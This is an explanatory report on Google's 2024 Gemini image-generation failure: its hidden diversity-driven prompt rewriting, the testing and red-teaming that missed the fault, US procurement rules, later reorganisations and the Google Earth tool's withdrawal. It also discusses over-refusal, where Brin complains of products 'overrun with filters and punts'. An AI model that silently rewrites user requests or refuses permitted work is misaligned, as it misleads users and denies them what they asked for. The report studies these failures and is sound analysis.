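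Balestri's racial figures may be exaggerated because they came from DeepFace, a classifier that got race wrong in 38% of the sample images that Huang and colleagues checked by hand. Balestri's separate skin-tone measurements also showed more variety in Google's pictures than in OpenAI's. The test used Google's developer interface, so it would not have captured any rewriting in the Gemini app. Google has also released Nano Banana 2 Lite since then. Neither study tested historical prompts on Google's models, so they do not show how those models would now draw a German soldier from 1943.

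Historical pictures would still be inaccurate without the diversity tuning. In *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) used three openly available models, with no diversity instruction, to generate 30,000 images of everyday activities in different periods. The images generally over-represented white people, though the comparison relied on GPT-4o's rough estimates of who would have been there. The models also included headphones in eighteenth-century scenes and a laptop in a 1930s scene. An automated check flagged anachronisms in a quarter of one model's pictures of the 1930s.

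### The "woke AI" order

The US government has since given its own explanation in an executive order, which President Donald Trump signed on 23 July 2025 and the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. The order states that "one major AI model" changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings because it was "trained to prioritize DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] requirements at the cost of accuracy". It does not name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* linked the passage to Gemini and to Meta's Imagine tool.

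The evidence supports much of this. Google admitted that diversity tuning produced inaccurate pictures, and Wan and colleagues showed the same effect in other models. But "prioritize" implies that Google weighed accuracy against diversity and chose diversity, whereas Raghavan described a failure to allow for exceptions. The best evidence for a deliberate choice is Solana's reporting on the engineering hours and warnings before launch, which relies entirely on anonymous sources. Google promised to correct the historical pictures only after the public complained, so the promise is weak evidence of its earlier priorities.

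The order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It does not cover what companies offer the public. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That rule could cover hidden prompt rewriting, if such rewriting counts as an ideological judgment.

The guidance for agencies is looser. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House budget office, gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and it expires after two years unless the office extends it. Agencies must ask vendors for basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model, and for a way to report biased answers. Asking about system prompts and bias tests is optional. Merve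 Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves. For image generators, agencies need only follow the guidance "where practicable", so a vendor could meet the minimum requirements without disclosing that its product rewrites prompts.

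## How Google tested and launched the feature, and what it changed

Google tested the image feature before releasing it. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that the feature went through several internal reviews, but that these did not cover all the ways it could fail. That fits Brin's phrase "not thorough testing", but it does not show whether Google ran too few tests, looked for the wrong fault or ignored a warning. More tests of the same kind would have helped only if Google had run too few.

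### What the testers were worried about

In March 2025, WIRED reported that few employees could test the unrestricted model. They feared it would produce racist stereotypes, asked for more time, and urged Google to block images of people.

The shortage of testers and time supports Brin's account. But the testers were worried about stereotyping, which is almost the opposite of what happened. A tester might ask for images of a chief executive and a criminal to see whether the first is always white and the second always Black. A varied set of faces would pass, so stronger diversity tuning would improve the results. Google could have run twice as many of these tests and still missed the problem with prompts like "German soldier".

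The word "unrestricted" could also mean that this version lacked the diversity tuning as well as the filters. If so, its testers were examining a model with the original bias, not the system that users received, and could not have found a fault that the tuning introduced.

The testers' request to block images of people is harder to reconcile with Brin's account. Google rejected it, then imposed the same block three weeks after launch. Blocking those images from the start would have prevented the episode. But the testers wanted the block because they feared racist pictures, so their request does not show that Google knew about the fault that users later found.

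A more damaging report came from Solana, whose sources said the Gemini team received a warning about "overdiversification" before launch and knew that its diversity measures worsened results even for harmless requests. If so, the company already knew about the problem, and poor testing is the wrong explanation. But Solana did not say who gave the warning or whether it mentioned historical pictures. That matters because a complaint that Gemini drew too few white mechanics would have been much easier to dismiss than a picture of a Black Wehrmacht soldier.

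### How many prompts would have found it

The choice of test prompts matters more than their number. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 triggers a fault, and testers try 1,000 prompts at random. The chance that all of them miss the fault is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the testers have about a 63% chance of catching it. To raise that to 95%, they would need about 3,000 random prompts.

If half of all requests for historical people triggered the fault, a tester who thought to try five of them would find it about 97% of the time.

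Testers also have to recognise a fault when they see it. If they are looking for stereotypes and notice only one in ten of the wrongly diverse pictures, the 1,000 random prompts reveal the problem less than 10% of the time. A small group of testers makes this worse, because people with the same worries tend to write similar prompts and overlook the same things.

After launch, heavy use makes even rare faults likely to surface. If users made a million requests a day, a fault that affects 1 in 1,000 requests would appear about 1,000 times daily, and only one user would need to post the result for it to become public.

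### Pressure to catch OpenAI

*How Google is changing to compete with ChatGPT* (2024), from The Verge, concluded from conversations with Google employees that the bad responses "slipped through testing because everyone felt rushed to ship". As an example, it said that Google had attached an older image model to the chatbot to release the feature faster.

The example is weak because Google had introduced Imagen 2 no more than two months before adding it to the chatbot, and OpenAI also used a separate image model, DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT. But the general claim fits WIRED's report that testers asked for more time. Bloomberg's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety* (2024) also described low morale among the people responsible for making Google's AI safe and accurate, who felt disempowered as the company sped up launches to keep pace with OpenAI.

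An anonymous former senior employee gave a much harsher account in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*. The source said that reviewers had judged the chatbot unsafe to release, and that the head of their team had edited their responses before passing the product up to leadership. The team head defended her decision by saying that the product was a preview, which would not usually get the full review. According to the source, colleagues who wanted to examine the underlying data were told that Google had to get to market because it was losing to ChatGPT.

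Most of this is about the launch review of Bard, long before the chatbot could generate images. It is evidence of how Google handled an earlier warning, but not of what anyone knew about Imagen 2 in February 2024. Google told Fox Business that the claims were old, came from one former employee, and misrepresented how it launches AI products.

The source described weaknesses in the review process that could have affected any product. Staff submitted cases through an online form called CHAOS (Case Assessment and Operation Sync). It sent no alerts, and reviewers had no deadline unless someone specified that a product was about to launch. Many reviewers lacked a technical background. They could ask a product team to run tests, but the team could refuse. The source also said that employees won promotion by launching products, which gave them little reason to welcome a delay.

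### Divided responsibility

In early 2024, Hassabis ran the research group that built the models, while Raghavan's search organisation put them into products. The Verge's writer had heard that the two were poorly aligned. Solana described a similar problem lower in the company, where thousands of people worked on separate pieces and rarely with each other. When other teams tried to help with Gemini, their efforts were "either lost or ignored". None of the employees he interviewed could name a person responsible for the failure.

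Even safety staff were divided. Solana's sources said the Responsible AI team championed the elaborate diversity system, but they described the Trust and Safety staff working on Gemini as pragmatic. The Trust and Safety staff did not base their rules on the policies Google Search had developed over many years.

This would explain how a warning could have failed to reach anyone able to act on it. Google's later reorganisations suggest it took the problem seriously, but putting everyone under one manager would not have helped if nobody had thought to test prompts about history.

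### Company culture

Some critics blamed Google's politics. Fortune (2024) reported that Thompson, the Stratechery writer, wanted Pichai to resign because of the culture Gemini had exposed. Almost everyone Solana interviewed used the phrase "culture of fear". They said employees were afraid to challenge the company's processes, including those on diversity.

Culture explains why white people were missing from the images better than haste does. A rushed company could just as easily have released a generator that drew only white people, which is close to what Balestri found in a later Google model. Employees who were afraid to question diversity measures might have noticed the problem and kept quiet.

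But the direction has a less political explanation. Google's photo service had once labelled Black people as gorillas, so its staff had good reason to concentrate on preventing another racist result. Solana himself thought the politics were only a symptom, and that Google's larger problem was that nobody was in charge. His interviewees had chosen to speak to a hostile publication and are unlikely to be typical of Google's employees, most of whom, he acknowledged, seemed happy.

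Solana also reported that the Gemini team saw the images of Black and Asian Nazis as the main failure, because they were offensive to people of colour, and was less concerned about the absence of white people from other images. Raghavan's apology had addressed both problems. If the team did see it that way, its next tests could have led it to fix the images of soldiers but overlook the problem with images of Swedish women.

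### Memo, weekend tests and job cuts

Pichai's memo of 27 February 2024 promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process, and more evaluation and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail), but it set no deadlines. Pichai told staff that Google had already seen "a substantial improvement on a wide range of prompts". Four days later, Brin gave a percentage for the improvement.

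Google improvised its immediate response. On the weekend that Brin spoke at AGI House, it wanted trust and safety staff on standby to test Gemini. Bloomberg quoted an email from a Google leader asking for volunteers in each block of time for "rapid adversarial testing on high priority topics". Such testing could stop the next embarrassing answer from spreading, but it was less likely to find faults on subjects that nobody had yet marked as a priority. In January, German soldiers would not have been an obvious priority.

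At the same time, Google was cutting jobs in the trust and safety solutions group. The cuts affected fewer than 10 of about 250 people, none of them working directly on Gemini, and Google said it had long planned them. They were too small to show that Google had abandoned safety work. A source also said the wider team had an overwhelming workload, which is more worrying because overworked testers are likely to stick to familiar prompts. Google said that reorganising the group would eventually let it add trust and safety roles.

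### Reorganisation and the return of images of people

In April 2024, Google made some of the structural changes it had promised. Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google's research division would move to DeepMind, closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility teams had recently joined the central Trust and Safety team, where Google was investing more in testing. Google was also standardising its launch requirements for AI features and spending more on red-teaming and on checks that answers were accurate and addressed the user's request.

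Standard requirements address one of the weaknesses that the Fox Business source described, since a product team finds it harder to refuse a test that every launch must pass. But Pichai did not say what the requirements were or whether a reviewer could stop a launch. The original feature would have passed a checklist that covered only stereotypes. Thoroughness was also not the note's only aim, since its stated purpose included helping Google "work better and faster".

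Google brought images of people back to the Gemini app in late August 2024, six months after pausing them, though Hassabis had predicted a pause of a couple of weeks. Google had by then moved to a newer image model, Imagen 3, and it offered the feature first to paying subscribers using English. The delay is good evidence that Google took the relaunch more seriously than the launch, and starting with fewer users limited the damage from anything it had missed.

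In October, Pichai moved the Gemini app team, led by Hsiao, from Raghavan's organisation to DeepMind, which put Hassabis in charge of both the models and the chatbot. The Verge reported that Google wanted to avoid blunders like the Nazi pictures and to improve the product faster. Pichai emphasised better feedback between teams and "fast deployment of our new models".

In a February 2026 update on AI responsibility, Google (2026) described its approach as fully embedded in product development, with automated adversarial testing and oversight by human experts. Automation makes it practical to try far more than 1,000 prompts, which helps with rare faults, but someone still has to decide what counts as a failure.

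### The Google Earth withdrawal

On 30 July 2026, Google added a "create image" button to Google Earth and withdrew it the next day. The tool used Nano Banana 2, one of Google's image generators, to make pictures from Google Earth's satellite, aerial and 3D data. Google had suggested using it to visualise history or plan real estate.

Researchers who use satellite images to check claims about wars and disasters objected immediately. In *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026), published by The Straits Times, the news agency AFP reported that its journalists had used the tool to fabricate an Iranian nuclear site, a bomb crater in Russia, a blast in Paris and an Islamic State training camp in Syria. GeoConfirmed, a volunteer group that verifies images from conflicts, said people were already using the tool to invent military positions and relabel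 buildings as schools.

Unlike Gemini in 2024, which altered users' requests, the Google Earth tool did exactly what users asked, so checking its pictures against the prompts would not have revealed the problem. A reviewer needed to ask how a propagandist would use the tool, a question AFP answered in a day.

Google's defence suggests that it had thought about misuse but underestimated it. The company said that the pictures carried watermarks, that its policies prohibited misinformation, and that generated images were not visible to other people in the main Google Earth service. But the watermark was invisible, so someone looking at a screenshot on social media would have no warning. The problem looks more like poor judgment about whether the safeguards were good enough than a lack of testing.

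This time, Google said people were sharing screenshots that appeared to break its rules, and that it would work on stronger guardrails. It did not blame its testing. Schenck (2026) pointed out in *Google Earth slams the brakes on Gemini image generation* that Google had given no details of the violations or of what the new guardrails would block.

A single withdrawn feature is limited evidence about a company that launches hundreds. Still, Google had standardised its launch requirements two years earlier, and they did not prevent it from releasing an image tool that it had to remove within a day because of the most obvious misuse. Google did react faster than it had with the Gemini app, which had gone on generating people for three weeks.

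### Brin's later calls for speed

Solana had expected Brin to take a larger role after the scandal, and he did, though he didn't return to an executive post. In February 2025, Brin sent a memo to DeepMind's Gemini staff, which The Verge published in full in *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*. He recommended working about 60 hours a week and coming into the office at least every weekday. He complained that Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds" (punts are evasive answers or refusals) and told staff to trust their users.

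The Verge's writer thought Brin seemed to be pushing to remove Gemini's guardrails. But refusing too many prompts was one of the two faults Raghavan had admitted, so Brin was partly asking for a correction Google had already promised. Removing filters would not have fixed the images of soldiers, which came from the diversity tuning.

Another passage in the memo is more relevant to the 2024 failure, though Brin did not mention the failure. He told staff to use a simple prompt where that worked instead of training a separate model, and he gave LoRA as an example of unnecessary complexity. Solana's sources said Google had used LoRA to train its prompt rewriter. Many AI teams use LoRA, so the memo does not confirm Solana's account, but Brin's advice would have ruled out the design Solana described.

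Like Brin, Pichai wanted more speed. PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks* noted that he had told employees a few months earlier that the company needed to move faster in 2025.

At Stanford in December 2025, Brin again said that Google had "messed up", this time by being too slow. Stanford eCorner's *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)* (2025) has the transcript. Brin said that Google had not taken its own research on language models seriously enough and had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". He credited OpenAI for going ahead.

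Later in the same talk, a student asked how young entrepreneurs could avoid repeating earlier mistakes. Brin again cited Google Glass and advised developing an idea fully before launching it. Otherwise, he said, costs and outside expectations rise until a company has to deliver by a certain date, even if the product isn't ready. This also fairly describes Google's position in February 2024. Brin did not explain how a company should decide when a chatbot that still gives foolish answers is ready to launch.

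Brin's influence has continued to grow. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was 'spiraling' before returning to work*, cited a September 2026 report that attributed this growth partly to his ability to cut through bureaucracy and secure resources. The Reuters report *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) said that Brin urged DeepMind to move faster at a town hall in April 2026, as Anthropic previewed a powerful new model. Cai's sources described a push to catch up with rivals, not a demand for weaker safeguards. Google was still willing to hold back a model over poor test results, at least in tests of ability. By August, it had delayed its next flagship Gemini model by two months because internal testing showed the model trailing competitors in areas such as coding.
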